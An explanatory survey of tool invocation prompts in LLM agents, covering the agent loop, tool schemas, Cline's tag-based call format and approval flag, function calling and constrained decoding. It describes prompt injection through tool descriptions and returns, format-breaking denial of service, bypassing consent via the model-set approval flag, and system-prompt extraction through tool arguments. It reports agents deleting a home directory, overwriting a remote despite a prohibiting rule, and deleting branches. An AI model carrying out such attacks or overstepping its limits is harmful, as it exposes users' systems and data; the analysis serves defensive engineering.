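# Tool invocation prompts in LLM-based agents: what they specify and why their security was neglected

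## What a tool invocation prompt is

A tool invocation prompt (TIP) is the part of a language model's input that concerns tool use. It lists the tools the model can call, specifies the format of a call and gives rules for using the tools. In the broadest sense, it also includes the results the tools return. A tool here is any function outside the model that a program can run on the model's behalf, such as a web search, a database query or a terminal command. An agent is a program that lets a language model use tools over several steps to finish a task. Coding agents, which write and run software, are a common kind.

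The term "tool invocation prompt" (TIP) comes from *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-based Agentic System*, a September 2025 security paper by Liu, Xie and colleagues. They described the TIP as the component of an agent that defines its tool-interaction protocols and security behaviour, and argued that researchers had overlooked its security. Whether that criticism is fair depends a good deal on which part of the prompt it refers to. The parts are easiest to see by following a single request through an agent.

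### The agent loop

A language model produces text and does nothing else. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications* draws the line in the same place: in the account given by *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), the model emits a call with parameters, and the surrounding system executes it, because that system holds the code, the service addresses and the credentials. The surrounding system is the client, the agent program around the model. One round of its work goes like this:

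1. The client assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the tool definitions, the user's request and the conversation so far.
2. The model writes its output. If that output contains a call, the call names a tool and gives values for the tool's arguments.
3. The parser, a piece of software that turns the model's output into a tool call, reads the output and either accepts the call or rejects it.
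4. The client runs the tool.
5. The client adds the result, the tool return, to the prompt and sends everything to the model again.

The loop stops when the model writes an answer that contains no tool call, or when something interrupts it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attaches a stop reason to each response. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the client continues the loop while that reason is "tool use" and exits on any other, such as a finished answer, a length limit or a refusal. OpenAI's *function calling* guide also has five steps, and the client likewise sends back the tool definition, the original prompt, the model's call and the tool's output before the model can answer.

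The model works from the text in front of it, so each new request has to carry the earlier messages, the model's own calls and all the returns. A return from the second step is still in the prompt at the tenth, unless the client has trimmed it. This buildup causes trouble even without an attack. *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that long tool responses quickly fill the limited amount of text a model can take in, and that noisy ones can disrupt its reasoning and cause further errors.

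Step 3 can work in two ways, according to *Takedown* (2025), a study of exploits against coding agents. The client can use the model provider's tool-calling interface or define its own call format, for example in XML, which marks up text with tags. *Takedown* favors the provider's interface for security because it includes some basic checks, such as refusing a call to a tool that is not on the list. But those checks vary between models, and *Takedown* concludes that the client still has to do its own.

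The client does not execute every tool call. Anthropic runs tools such as web search on its own servers, and one request can trigger several searches before a response comes back. The response then lists the calls and their results, usually after they have finished.

### A weather tool, from definition to answer

Anthropic's documentation uses a weather lookup as its running example. A tool definition, as Anthropic's *Define tools* sets it out, has a name, a description in prose and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments a call takes and their types. Trimmed and lightly reworded, the weather tool looks like this:

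```
{"name": "get_weather",
 "description": "Looks up the weather right now in one place.",
 "input_schema": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {"location": {"type": "string"}},
   "required": ["location"]}}
```

The schema requires one argument, a location, given as a string. Anthropic's fuller version adds an optional unit, which must be Celsius or Fahrenheit. All of this goes into the model's prompt along with the other text.

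Now a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. In the round trip that Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* walks through, the model answers with a call, which in simplified form is:

```
{"type": "tool_use", "id": "call-1",
 "name": "get_weather",
 "input": {"location": "San Francisco, CA"}}
```

Nothing has happened in the world yet. The client reads the call, runs its lookup and puts the outcome in a block of its own:

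```
{"type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "call-1",
 "content": "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy"}
```

The identifier matches the tool's result to the call. Once the result is in its prompt, the model writes a sentence giving the user the temperature and cloud cover, and the loop ends.

The content field of the return is free text. A weather service could put a paragraph about something else there, and the client would by default pass it to the model as it would a forecast. In Anthropic's format, the block is sent inside a message with the user's role, as the code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows. A label marks the block as a tool result to distinguish it from what the user typed, but how much weight the model gives that label depends on its training.

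The schema offers limited protection because it constrains only the form of a call, not whether the call makes sense. Anthropic warns that if a user asks for the weather without naming a city, some models may guess one, such as New York. A parser would accept that call because the tool name and argument type are correct, and the user would get the weather for a city they didn't mention.

The model never receives a tool's code, only its definition and the results of calls. Before the first call, it has only the definition and whatever it learned about similar tools in training, so the description matters a great deal. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tool use works, and recommends at least three or four sentences covering when to use the tool and when not to. In its example of a tool that looks up share prices, the poor description is one short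 line, while the good one specifies which exchanges are covered, which currency the price is in and what the tool will not return. This is sound engineering advice, but it should also worry security researchers, because there is no obvious reason why a dishonest description could not steer the model's choice of tools just as strongly.

### The prompt in symbols

Liu, Xie and colleagues give the loop a formal version, which is short enough to state in full. With "+" for the joining of texts, it amounts to this:

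```
S = G + D
P = S + U + A + C
C(t+1) = C(t) + r(t)
```

*S* is the system prompt, the standing text that the client supplies before the user types anything. It consists of *G*, the general instructions (what sort of assistant this is and how it should behave), and *D*, the tool descriptions. *P* is the full prompt sent to the model. It contains *S*; *U*, the user's messages; *A*, the assistant part, which is what the model has written so far; and *C*, the contextual part, which is the material the client gathers along the way. *t* counts the steps of the loop, and *r(t)* is the return of the tool that ran at step *t*. The third line means that each return is added to the end of *C* and included in the next prompt.

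For the weather tool, *D* holds the definition of `get_weather` and *U* holds the question about San Francisco. *C* starts empty. The model reads *P* and writes the call. The client runs the lookup, and the result, *r(0)*, is the line about 15 degrees and some cloud. That line becomes *C(1)*. The model then reads the longer *P* and writes the answer.

The formula groups the parts of a prompt but does not show their layout. In a real prompt, user messages, calls and returns alternate, and the order inside *S* varies. When a developer sends tool definitions to Anthropic's interface, Anthropic's software builds a system prompt that puts the formatting instructions and the definitions before the developer's own system prompt.

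Still, the symbols bring out a difference in timing that the rest of the subject depends on. The contents of *D* are in the prompt from the first step and stay there, whether or not the model ever calls the tool in question. The contents of *C* arrive only after a call. Somebody who controls a tool can thus place text in front of the model at two moments: through the definition before the tool has run, and through the return afterwards. And *D* sits inside the system prompt, next to the developer's own instructions, even when the developer did not write it. (Some newer clients hold back the full definition until the model needs it, which changes the timing.)

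### What the term covers

On the definition that Liu and colleagues use, a tool invocation prompt has four kinds of content:

- the descriptions of the tools, with their arguments;
- the call format, meaning the syntax the model has to follow for the parser to recognise a call;
- the safety instructions about tools, for instance that the model should ask the user before it runs a command that could delete files;
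- the tool returns.

The first three belong to the system prompt and the last to the contextual part, so nobody can extract the TIP and inspect it as a single block of text. Its parts also change at different rates.

The term is also very broad if it includes what tools return. A web page that an agent has fetched is then part of the tool invocation prompt, and so is an email, a log file or a comment in somebody else's source code. That reading covers nearly everything an agent reads apart from the user's own words and the general instructions, while a narrow reading covers only a few pages of text that a developer wrote and could review. Claims about "the security of the TIP" can be true under one reading and false under the other. For example, attacks through fetched content had a research literature well before September 2025, so a charge of neglect fits tool returns less well than it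 fits the tool definitions or the call format. The following sections therefore specify which part each claim covers.

A safety instruction in the prompt, such as "ask before deleting files", is only a request to the model. A check in the client's code can enforce the same rule because it runs on every call, whatever the model has written, and lets the client refuse to proceed. *Agentao* (2026), which presents a control layer for tool-using agents, cites work arguing that safeguards based on the model alone are insufficient where the stakes are high, and that enforceable rules about data flows and sequences of tool calls should back them up.

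### Who writes it, and what the user sees

At least three parties write the text, and the model receives all of it in a single prompt.

| Part | Who writes it | What the user usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| General and safety instructions | Client developer | Nothing, unless the developer publishes them |
| Definitions of built-in tools | Client developer, sometimes the model provider | Tool names at most |
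| Definitions of added tools | Tool provider | A name, perhaps a short description in a settings menu |
| Call format | Model provider or client developer | Nothing |
| Tool returns | The tool, and whoever wrote the content it fetched | A summary, or the text itself if the user opens it |

The client developer, the company or person who builds the agent, writes the general instructions, the safety instructions and the definitions of the tools that ship with the product. Some developers also write the call format. Cline's developers, for example, have put it in the coding agent's system prompt in plain words.

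When a developer uses the model provider's function calling interface, they send the tool definitions separately and receive calls in a structured form. The provider sets the call format and adds its own text to the prompt, so even the person who built the client has not written the whole prompt. Anthropic's documented template begins with a line telling the model that it has tools, followed by formatting instructions and the tool definitions, with the developer's system prompt further down. The published version shows where the formatting instructions go but replaces their wording with a placeholder. For Claude Opus 5.5 at the default setting, the provider's addition is 286 tokens (word fragments, the units in which models process text), not counting the tool definitions.

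The provider can also shape tool use through training. Anthropic publishes the schemas for a few common tools, including one that runs shell commands and one that edits files, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs that used those exact schemas. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom equivalents. Some of the information Claude uses to call them is therefore stored in its weights and can't be found by reading the prompt.

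The tool provider is whoever offers a tool for other people's agents to use, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which a client fetches tool definitions from separate programs called servers. A user who connects a server adds text by its author to the prompt, usually without reading it. Tool outputs can also add text from people who have no relationship with the agent. These include web page authors who don't know that an agent will read their page, and malicious ones who do.

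The user sees only the request, the final answer and, in many clients, a preview of a tool call and its arguments before it runs. The preview is useful, but it shows what the model decided to do without the text that led to that decision. *Agentao* also cites threat-modelling work on MCP that criticised clients for showing too little about tool parameters and how the model reached its decisions. Outside researchers mostly cannot check the system prompts of commercial coding agents either, because vendors keep them private, so the researchers work from extracted copies.

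### The security terms

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions hidden in text that it should treat as data. It is called indirect prompt injection when the attacker plants the instructions in outside material for the agent to pick up. For example, the weather service's response could contain, after the temperature, a request to open one of the user's files and pass its contents to another tool. The attack works if the model acts on the request instead of reading it as part of the weather report, and the client doesn't stop the resulting call.

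The prompt has no hard boundary between instructions and data, because a language model takes in both as one sequence of text. Databases once had a related problem, and the standard fix was to send the command and the user's data separately, so that the data could not be run as a command. Labels can mark where a tool return begins and ends, and a model can be trained to treat the labelled text as data, but unlike the database fix, this training works only most of the time.

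Remote code execution (RCE) means that an attacker gets someone else's computer to run code the attacker chose. In ordinary software, this usually requires a programming error. An agent with a terminal tool is designed to run commands, so an attacker only has to influence which command the model writes.

Denial of service (DoS) means preventing people from using a system. Agents are vulnerable to a form of it that ordinary programs are not, because an agent works only while the model writes calls that the parser can read. Text that disrupts the call format could stall the agent.

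Prompt injection is a method attackers can use to achieve remote code execution or denial of service. *Takedown* distinguishes two ways to get from the injection to those outcomes. The attacker may misuse a tool the agent is allowed to use, for example by having it write to a file the user never meant it to touch. Or the attacker may get the agent to call a tool that was supposed to be unavailable, which bypasses any limits the user has set. A parser that checks each call against the list of permitted tools helps with the second problem but not the first.

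### What became of the term

The term "tool invocation prompt" has had limited use. The paper that introduced it reported attacks on real coding agents. A later revision has a new title, and neither that title nor the new abstract uses the term, referring instead to hijacking "tool invocation". The revised text also separates the tool description from the tool return, which the original term covered together, and treats them as two channels through which an attacker can reach the model. The project's website still uses the original title and term.

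The abbreviation "TIP" also has another meaning. *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization* uses it for tool-integrated planning, in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Other writers use different names for the text of a tool invocation prompt. Anthropic calls it a "tool use system prompt", and *Agentao* uses "tool metadata" for names and descriptions. A literature search for "tool invocation prompt" alone will therefore miss most of the work on it.

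## A call format written into the prompt: the coding agent Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers run in a code editor or a terminal. For much of its history, its whole tool protocol was ordinary text in the system prompt. Headings and short paragraphs defined the tools, and a set of tags formed the call format. In *Chapter 4*, published on Cline's blog, Eom (2025) compared the model to a web application that calls its server, with the system prompt as both the specification of the calls and the manual for using them.

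The approach is older than Cline. In 2022 Yao and colleagues published ReAct, a prompting method in which the model alternates between a line of reasoning and a line naming an action, and the surrounding program adds the action's result. Their prompts taught this pattern through a few worked examples. LangChain, a programming library released the same year, turned it into reusable templates that listed the tools with brief descriptions, then gave the exact labels the model had to write before an action and its input. A short piece of code searched the output for those labels and raised an error if it couldn't find them. Cline's tags do the same job but also mark where each argument ends, which helps when an argument is an entire source file.

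### The command tool, field by field

Cline runs terminal commands with a tool called `execute_command`. Eom says Cline uses it to check its own work, for instance by building the project and reading the error messages. Xie and colleagues, whose paper coined the term "tool invocation prompt", print a simplified version of the tool's definition, which has four parts.

The description states in two short sentences that the tool requests to run a command-line program and that the model should adapt the command to the user's system. Only the model uses this description, not the client.

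The `command` argument is required and takes any valid command, which the user's computer will execute. A wrong value can do more harm here than in the weather example, where it produced a forecast for the wrong city. The definition doesn't restrict the command, so this one field covers nearly everything the user's account can do, from listing a folder to wiping it.

The `requires_approval` argument is also required and must be true or false. The model should write "true" for commands with a real impact, such as installing, deleting, changing the configuration or using the network, and "false" for reading files, building a project or running a local server.

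The usage template is a dummy call with a placeholder in each slot. The full prompt also contains finished examples, and *最顶尖的Prompt都是怎么写*, a Chinese-language commentary on Cline's prompt, reproduces one in which the model starts a development server:

```
<execute_command>
<command>npm run dev</command>
<requires_approval>false</requires_approval>
</execute_command>
```

The model can learn from this both where the tags go and that a command of this sort doesn't need anyone's approval.

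### What the parser does with a call

A parser for this format looks for an opening tag that matches a tool's name and collects the arguments between it and the closing tag. From the example above, it gets the tool name, the command `npm run dev` and the value "false". If the required arguments are present, the client runs the tool once any needed approval is given. Anything outside the tags is ordinary text for the user.

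If the model omits a closing tag or an argument, or misspells the tool's name, the client can't safely guess the correct call. A truncated command may still be valid, and a deletion with half its path missing could remove far more than the full path would have. It is safer for the client to run nothing and send the model an error message, as text, so that it can try again.

That works if the mistake was a slip, but it works badly if something in the prompt keeps causing it. The text responsible is still there on the next attempt, along with the failed call and the error message, so the model may well write the same faulty call again. To the user, the agent appears to be working but makes no progress, and every attempt costs money.

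Sessions can get stuck like this without any attacker. According to the *Cline Changelog* (2026), Cline's developers added detection of repeated failures in January 2026 because a file edit that kept failing could send the agent into endless retries. A similar problem turned up in another editing tool that September. The model would leave out the text to be replaced, and the client's error message was so terse that some models re-sent the identical call until the task stopped. Releasebot's *Cline Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of Cline's notes, reports that the developers reworded the message to name the file and explain how to recover. Because the model receives the error message as a tool return, this fix was an edit to the prompt.

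Another remedy is to make the parser less strict. Cline's software development kit (SDK), the reusable core of the agent, used to reject a whole call if the model put quotation marks around a line number. It now accepts the number with or without them, according to NewReleases' *cline/cline sdk/sdk/v0.0.67*. But leniency can hide a failure. Releasebot records that the command tool treated an empty list of commands as a success until October 2026, so the model received no sign that nothing had run.

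Xie and colleagues exploited this weakness by placing text in a tool's description that led the model to write calls the parser would reject. The result is denial of service through bad formatting (a later section gives the success rates). The attack doesn't require the model to do anything dangerous, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests would probably have nothing to refuse. The damage is limited, though. The user loses a session and some money but no files, and once the user identifies the tool responsible, removing it should end the problem.

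### Who decides that a command is safe

An agent that asks before every command soon becomes tiresome, so Cline lets users waive the question. Cline's *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode*, a page of its documentation, describes two settings for terminal commands, one for "safe" commands and one that extends the permission to all commands. Together with the model's flag, they give this rule:

```
"safe" off                              -> ask the user
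"safe" on,  requires_approval = false   -> run
"safe" on,  requires_approval = true    -> ask the user
"safe" on and "all" on                  -> run
```

The client applies the rule in code, so no text in the prompt can alter it. But the model sets the value of `requires_approval`. Cline discloses that it uses no fixed list of permitted commands, that the model marks each command, and that the documentation's examples of safe and unsafe commands are "not guarantees".

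How much protection the flag adds depends on one conditional probability. Let *h* be the event that the model writes a harmful command, and *f* the event that it marks the command as safe. For a user who has allowed only safe commands, the chance that a harmful command runs without a question is:

```
P(h and f) = P(h) × P(f | h)
```

If the model chooses a bad command by accident, the second factor may be small, because a model that has misread the task can still recognise that a command deletes something. Prompt injection can raise both factors together, because the attacker's text is in the prompt both when the model writes the command and when it writes the flag. Xie and colleagues identify the flag as the weak spot in the tool's definition, since anyone who controls it can bypass the user's consent and achieve remote code execution.

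The model can also set the flag wrongly by mistake. Cline's documentation lists `npm run build` among the commands that commonly count as safe, but this command runs whatever script the project's configuration file defines as "build". If the project came from a stranger, so did the script, and the model may never have opened the file.

There is some second-hand evidence that mislabelling happens in practice. theorydelta's *Cline's .clinerules Has No Enforcement* (2026), an anonymous guide, lists reports from Cline's public issue tracker. In one, the model classed a command that deletes the user's home directory as safe, and the client ran it without asking. In another, the client automatically approved a change to a live server cluster. A handful of complaints can't establish a rate for a product with millions of users, but they do suggest that *P(f | h)* isn't negligible even when nobody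 is attacking.

theorydelta concludes that one system can't reliably both choose an action and guard against it. That seems right for the case of an attack and too strong as a general verdict. The model sees the command, its arguments and the task, while a fixed list sees only the command, and for honest mistakes a fallible warning beats none. The relevant comparison is also with what users would otherwise do. Cline offers a "YOLO mode" that approves everything, and a user worn down by constant questions might turn it on.

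An intermediate design moves the judgement to a different model. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, model-based classifiers decide on approvals. One layer of defence covers what Claude reads and another covers what it does. Anthropic built the mode partly in response to accidents. Its internal incident log includes the deletion of remote branches after Claude misread an instruction, and an attempt to run migrations on a production database. Anthropic attributes these to an overeager model. A classifier can also make mistakes, but its verdict is no longer part of the same output as the command.

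*Takedown*, the study of eight coding agents, identifies approval by a language model as a component that is crucial to understanding the threats but that previous analyses left out. The study does not name the agents it tested, so its findings are not evidence about Cline in particular.

### The same decision in code

Cline's SDK instead lets developers attach a policy to each tool, as Cline's *Permission Handling* explains. The policy lets the tool run immediately, makes it wait for approval, or hides it from the model. The client looks up the policy by the tool's name, so if the command tool's policy is to wait, the client waits regardless of the wording in a tool description or web page.

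The guarantee is firm, but it covers only individual calls to tools that have a policy. A tool without one is enabled and runs without the user's approval, so a developer who forgets to write a policy gets the permissive setting. Cline also notes that when the user rejects a call, the agent may try another tool to accomplish the same goal. A strict policy on the terminal therefore protects less if another tool can do similar damage and has no policy.

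Policies by tool name are also coarse, because listing a folder and erasing it go through the same tool. For finer control, the SDK lets developers supply a function that inspects each call, and the documentation includes a sample that is meant to approve harmless commands and deny the rest. The sample turns the call's input into JSON text and checks whether that text begins with a permitted command such as `ls`. But JSON text of this kind begins with a brace, a bracket or a quotation mark, so the check as printed should always fail, and the function would err on the safe side by denying every command. A repaired version would have a less obvious problem, because a shell accepts several commands on one line and a harmful command could follow a permitted one.

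Claude Code has a fixed rule for one especially damaging case. Anthropic documents that no allow rule can approve the removal of certain critical paths in advance, so the client asks every time, regardless of how the model classifies the command. The client still has to recognise the deletion, and it might miss one that happens inside a script.

Cline also used to show a separate auto-approve checkbox for each tool from an MCP server, but its approval code did not distinguish between those tools. The developers hid the checkboxes in August 2026 because the boxes had no effect, and one switch now governs all MCP tools, according to Releasebot.

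### Rules addressed to every tool

The approval argument belongs to one tool, but some prompts also contain safety instructions for all tools, or for all tools of a certain origin. Xie and colleagues give an example with two rules for tools that arrive through the Model Context Protocol. The model must not use malicious servers, even when told to. It may use a server's description to understand the server, but must not let the description change its security rules.

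The first rule provides little guidance because it doesn't define "malicious" or give the model any way to detect it. Most of the model's information about a server comes from the server's author, and an author with bad intentions won't disclose them. At best, the rule makes the model more cautious about descriptions that contain odd requests.

The second rule is better because the model can apply it without judging anyone's character. It tells the model to treat descriptions as information, not as commands. A model that has learned to make such distinctions may follow the rule most of the time. But the rule and the description it is meant to contain are both text in the same prompt, and the client does not check whether the model followed the rule. If the model obeys a description anyway, the parser receives a call that looks like any other.

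A developer could only partly replace the two rules with code. Code can refuse every server that is not on a list, or ask the user before a new server's first call. But it can't detect malice, or tell whether a sentence in a description is helpful guidance or an attempt at manipulation. Developers use prose instructions partly because they cover cases that nobody has managed to write as a check.

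Cline users can also write prose rules in a project file called `.clinerules`, which the client inserts into the prompt. theorydelta cites a report that the agent overwrote the remote copy of a project even though such a file prohibited it. The guide recommends enforcing such prohibitions by protecting the branch on the remote server, which will then reject the change regardless of what the model has read.

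### What changed after 2025

Cline has moved most of its protocol out of prose since version 3.20.8, released in 2025. The main step came on 31 October 2025. Baumann (2025) announced in *Cline v3.35* that, for newer models, the client had stopped declaring its tools in the system prompt and now sent the definitions separately through the model provider's calling interface. Baumann reported fewer invalid responses, about 15 percent fewer tokens per request and the ability to run several calls at once. Models without support for the provider's interface kept the text format. Roo Code (2025), a coding agent derived from Cline, made the same switch its default in December and kept the tags as an option.

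The October release also removed the main switch for auto-approval, which is now always on, along with the limit on how many requests the agent could make. The settings for each kind of action remain, and Cline still recommends leaving auto-approval off for commands unless there is a specific reason to enable it.

In May 2026, *Introducing Cline SDK* (Huang, 2026) reported a larger rebuild, in which the team had rewritten the prompts and rethought how it defines tools and presents them to the model. The command-line version already ran on the new core, and the editor extensions were still moving over. The command tool in the new core is called `run_commands`. According to Cline's *Tools*, the SDK sends each tool to the model as a name, a description and a schema.

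The descriptions still carry instructions, including safety instructions. In September 2026 the developers changed the command tool's description to name the edition of PowerShell, a Windows command shell, on the user's machine and to tell the model to run commands directly. In October they added guidance for PowerShell users that tells the model to confirm recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it, before running them. Releasebot lists this change among the fixes. It may well prevent accidents, but it is a sentence in a description and has the same standing as the guideline on malicious servers.

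It is less clear whether the approval argument survives. Cline's page on auto-approval still describes a flag that the model sets, but the page is undated, and the SDK's documentation covers only policies and approval functions. If the current extension still uses the flag, the move to structured definitions does not make it more trustworthy, since a schema checks only the form of the model's answer.

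## Function calling: a call format set by the model provider

When Cline moved to structured definitions, its developers stopped writing the tool descriptions into their own prompt, but the model still receives them as part of its prompt. In function calling, the provider converts the definitions back into text. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, in a syntax it has trained the model on, and bills them as input tokens.

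A misleading sentence in a tool description therefore reaches the model by either route. With function calling, however, the provider parses the model's output. It can also restrict which tokens the model may produce while writing a call, which a client that rents a model over the internet can't do by itself.

### One definition, from JSON to text and back

OpenAI does not publish the exact text it generates for its commercial models. It does for gpt-oss, its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They use a prompt format called Harmony, which OpenAI documents with another weather tool. The developer starts with a definition like this one, trimmed and lightly reworded:

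```
{"name": "get_current_weather",
 "description": "Current weather for one place.",
 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "location": {"type": "string",
                  "description": "City and state"},
     "format": {"type": "string",
                "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"],
                "default": "celsius"}},
   "required": ["location"]}}
```

OpenAI's software rewrites it in a notation modelled on TypeScript, a programming language:

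```
namespace functions {

// Current weather for one place.
type get_current_weather = (_: {
  // City and state
  location: string,
  format?: "celsius" | "fahrenheit", // default: celsius
}) => any;

}
```

The two permitted units are now alternatives separated by a bar, and the question mark means that the model may leave the unit out. The return type is always `any`, so the model can't tell from it what the tool will return. The description is now a comment, which would have no effect when an ordinary program runs but here may influence the model more than any other line in the definition.

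This text goes into the developer message, below the developer's own instructions. Descriptions of the tools that OpenAI trained the model to use (a Python interpreter and a browser) go into a separate system message, which takes priority if the two messages conflict.

Now a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model first writes a line of reasoning, then begins a new message. The header of that message names a recipient, `functions.get_current_weather`, and a channel, which is a label for the purpose of the output. Reasoning has one channel, answers for the user have another, and function calls normally go to a third. The body of the message is `{"location": "San Francisco"}`. After it, the model produces a special token that means "call", and the software running the model stops generating. The software reads the recipient and the body, and the client receives something like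 this:

```
{"type": "function_call", "call_id": "call-1",
 "name": "get_current_weather",
 "arguments": "{\"location\": \"San Francisco\"}"}
```

The arguments are a JSON string, which the client still has to parse. The client then runs the lookup and supplies the result, which enters the prompt as a message under the tool's name. The next request also has to include the model's reasoning from before the call, because the model hasn't finished it.

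A special token is a single entry in the model's vocabulary that the format reserves for marking structure. This improves on Cline's tags, which are ordinary characters that any web page can contain. If the software encodes all outside material as plain text, a web page can spell out a special token's name without producing the token. But persuasive text on the page can still lead the model to produce the real token, and the resulting call is as valid as any other.

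The conversion is also easy to get wrong. The recipient can appear in two places in the header, so a parser that looks in only one will miss calls. Companies that host gpt-oss for others have to convert requests to Harmony themselves, and OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that a mistake in this conversion will at the very least make function calling worse. A developer who sends the same definition to two hosts may therefore get different behaviour from the same model.

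### Anthropic's prompt and parser

In the system prompt it builds, Anthropic tells the model to write simple values as they are, and lists and objects as JSON. The output need not be valid XML, because software parses it with regular expressions, a standard way of searching text for patterns. LangChain used much the same technique in 2022, but the code now runs on the provider's side.

The resemblance comes from an earlier arrangement, which Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* documents. Developers put the definitions into the prompt themselves, under the same opening line that Anthropic's software now inserts. They set the closing tag of a call as a stop signal, ran the function when generation stopped there, and pasted the result back between another pair of tags. Anthropic later took over writing the prompt text and parsing the calls.

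Even some settings that look like switches work partly through text. On models that allow it, a developer can force a tool call, and Anthropic then writes the beginning of the model's answer so that the model has to continue with the call. Claude Opus 5.5 rejects requests to force a call. Forcing a call also increases the text that Anthropic adds to the prompt, by 120 tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5 according to its published figures. Sample inputs, which a developer can attach to a tool definition, also go into the prompt and add roughly 20 to 200 tokens each.

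### Chat templates for other open-weight models

Developers of other open-weight models mostly do this conversion with a chat template, a short program supplied with the model's files. It turns a list of messages and tool definitions into a single string in the format used in the model's training. Many templates follow ChatML, an older format that marks where each message starts and ends. The blog post *ChatML vs Harmony* notes that in such models, tool definitions and calls sit inside XML-style tags.

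The template for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, for example, lists tool definitions as JSON in the system message and instructs the model to write each call as a JSON object between two tags. Meta's template for Llama 3.1 puts the definitions in the first user message by default. A weather tool's definition can therefore appear alongside the developer's instructions in one model's prompt and alongside the user's question in another's. A developer who only handles the JSON may not notice the difference, but it could matter if the model gives system and user messages different weight.

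### Strict schemas and constrained decoding

By default, a model follows a schema only because training has made it likely to. OpenAI calls this "best effort". Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs the number of passengers as an integer. The model might instead write "two", or the digit 2 in quotation marks, and either could break the developer's code.

Both providers offer a strict mode that prevents this. It relies on constrained decoding, which changes how the software picks each token. Normally the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. In strict mode, the provider first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determine which tokens can legally come next. At each step the software discards every other token and rescales what is left. If *p(v)* is the model's probability for token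 *v*, and *A* is the set of tokens that the grammar allows at that point, the new probability is:

```
p'(v) = p(v) / Z    if v is in A
p'(v) = 0           otherwise

Z = the sum of p(u) over all u in A
```

Suppose the model has just written the name of the passenger field and assigns probabilities of 0.6 to a quotation mark, 0.3 to the digit 2 and 0.1 to the digit 3. The schema requires an integer, so the software discards the quotation mark. The remaining probabilities sum to *Z* = 0.4, and dividing by *Z* gives the two digits probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

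After the constraint is applied, the digit 2 is still three times as likely as the digit 3. Constrained decoding adds no information about how many people are travelling, so if something in the prompt has made the model favour the wrong number, the constraint does not correct it.

The developer gets a call that parses, names an existing tool, and includes all required arguments in the right types. This should block most of the denial of service described for Cline, because the software would discard tokens that break the format. This guarantee would not help if the attacker's text led the model to write no call, or to repeat a valid but useless one.

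The guarantee has exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a refusal takes precedence over the schema, and a response that hits its length limit may break off mid-call. A value from a fixed list can also come back with different capitalisation without raising an error, so Anthropic recommends that clients ignore case when comparing values. OpenAI switches strict mode off when a fine-tuned model (one a customer has trained further) makes several calls in one turn.

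Strict mode also supports only part of the schema language. Anthropic does not accept minimum or maximum values, so a developer can't cap a payment at 500 dollars in the schema. The flight-booking example instead lists the integers from 1 to 10 as the only permitted passenger numbers, which would be awkward for dollar amounts.

A request to Anthropic can include at most 20 strict tools, because complicated schemas take a long time to compile. Anthropic suggests reserving strict mode for tools where a schema violation would cause real problems. An agent connected to several MCP servers can easily have more than 20 tools, and the client developer then has to decide which ones will not use strict mode.

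### What a valid call can still get wrong

A strict schema for Cline's command tool would still accept any command, because that field is a free string. It would also accept an approval flag of "false" on a command that deletes the user's files.

Free-form string arguments can also leak information. *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found in tests that a tool could obtain a coding agent's hidden system prompt by including an argument for it. Models that would have refused a direct request often filled in the field. The researchers suggest that models treat filling in arguments as a routine task, where their training against leaks applies less well. A strict schema would not prevent this, and might help the attacker by making the field compulsory.

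The protection a schema gives depends mostly on how narrow it is. OpenAI advises developers to use fixed lists of values where possible, and not to make the model supply a value that the client already has. For example, if the user has picked an order from a menu, the refund tool should have no argument for the order number, and the client's code should add it. OpenAI recommends this for reliability, but it also improves security. Instructions hidden in an email could still trigger the refund, but they couldn't redirect it to another order, because the call has no field for the order number.

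This works for refunds and weather reports but works badly for coding agents, whose most useful tool is a terminal that accepts any command. If a developer restricted the terminal to a short list of commands, the agent could no longer do much of what people use it for.

### Is the provider's interface safer?

*Takedown* favours function calling for its basic checks on calls. One of the eight agents in the study used its own XML format instead, and its parser did not check whether a requested tool was currently allowed. Injected text could therefore make the agent write a file even in a read-only mode.

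That is a missing check in the client, and its developers could add it without giving up XML. The case for the provider's interface is therefore that providers are less likely than client developers to forget such checks. But *Takedown* also found that, while OpenAI, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok validated tool names, Anthropic's interface converted any correctly formatted call into structured data, whatever tool it named. Agents that relied on Anthropic to validate tool names were therefore left without that check.

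Anthropic's documentation has changed since *Takedown* appeared in September 2025. Two months later, in an edition of *Structured outputs*, Anthropic introduced strict tool use as a public beta for two models, with guaranteed validation of tool names as well as inputs. The feature has since left beta, and Anthropic now promises that in strict mode the tool name always belongs to a tool that the developer provided or one that Anthropic runs.

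But strict mode is optional, and the developer must turn it on for each tool. Anthropic's ready-made toolsets for operating a computer or a browser do not support it, although a wrong call there could do a lot of damage. Anthropic makes no comparable promise for tools outside strict mode. It may also have fixed the default behaviour, but until this is retested, developers should assume that a call can still contain an unlisted name.

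Even a perfect check by the provider would only compare calls with the list of tools that the client sent. If a user disables a tool but the client keeps sending its definition, the provider has no reason to reject a call to it. A developer could keep the list unchanged simply to save money, since providers charge less for prompt text that they have already processed. OpenAI lets developers keep the full list in the prompt and restrict calls to a subset through a separate setting, but the developer then has to keep that setting in line with the user's choices. OpenAI's sample code for handling calls raises an error when it meets an unknown function name, which fits the advice in *Takedown* that the client should validate calls whatever the provider does.

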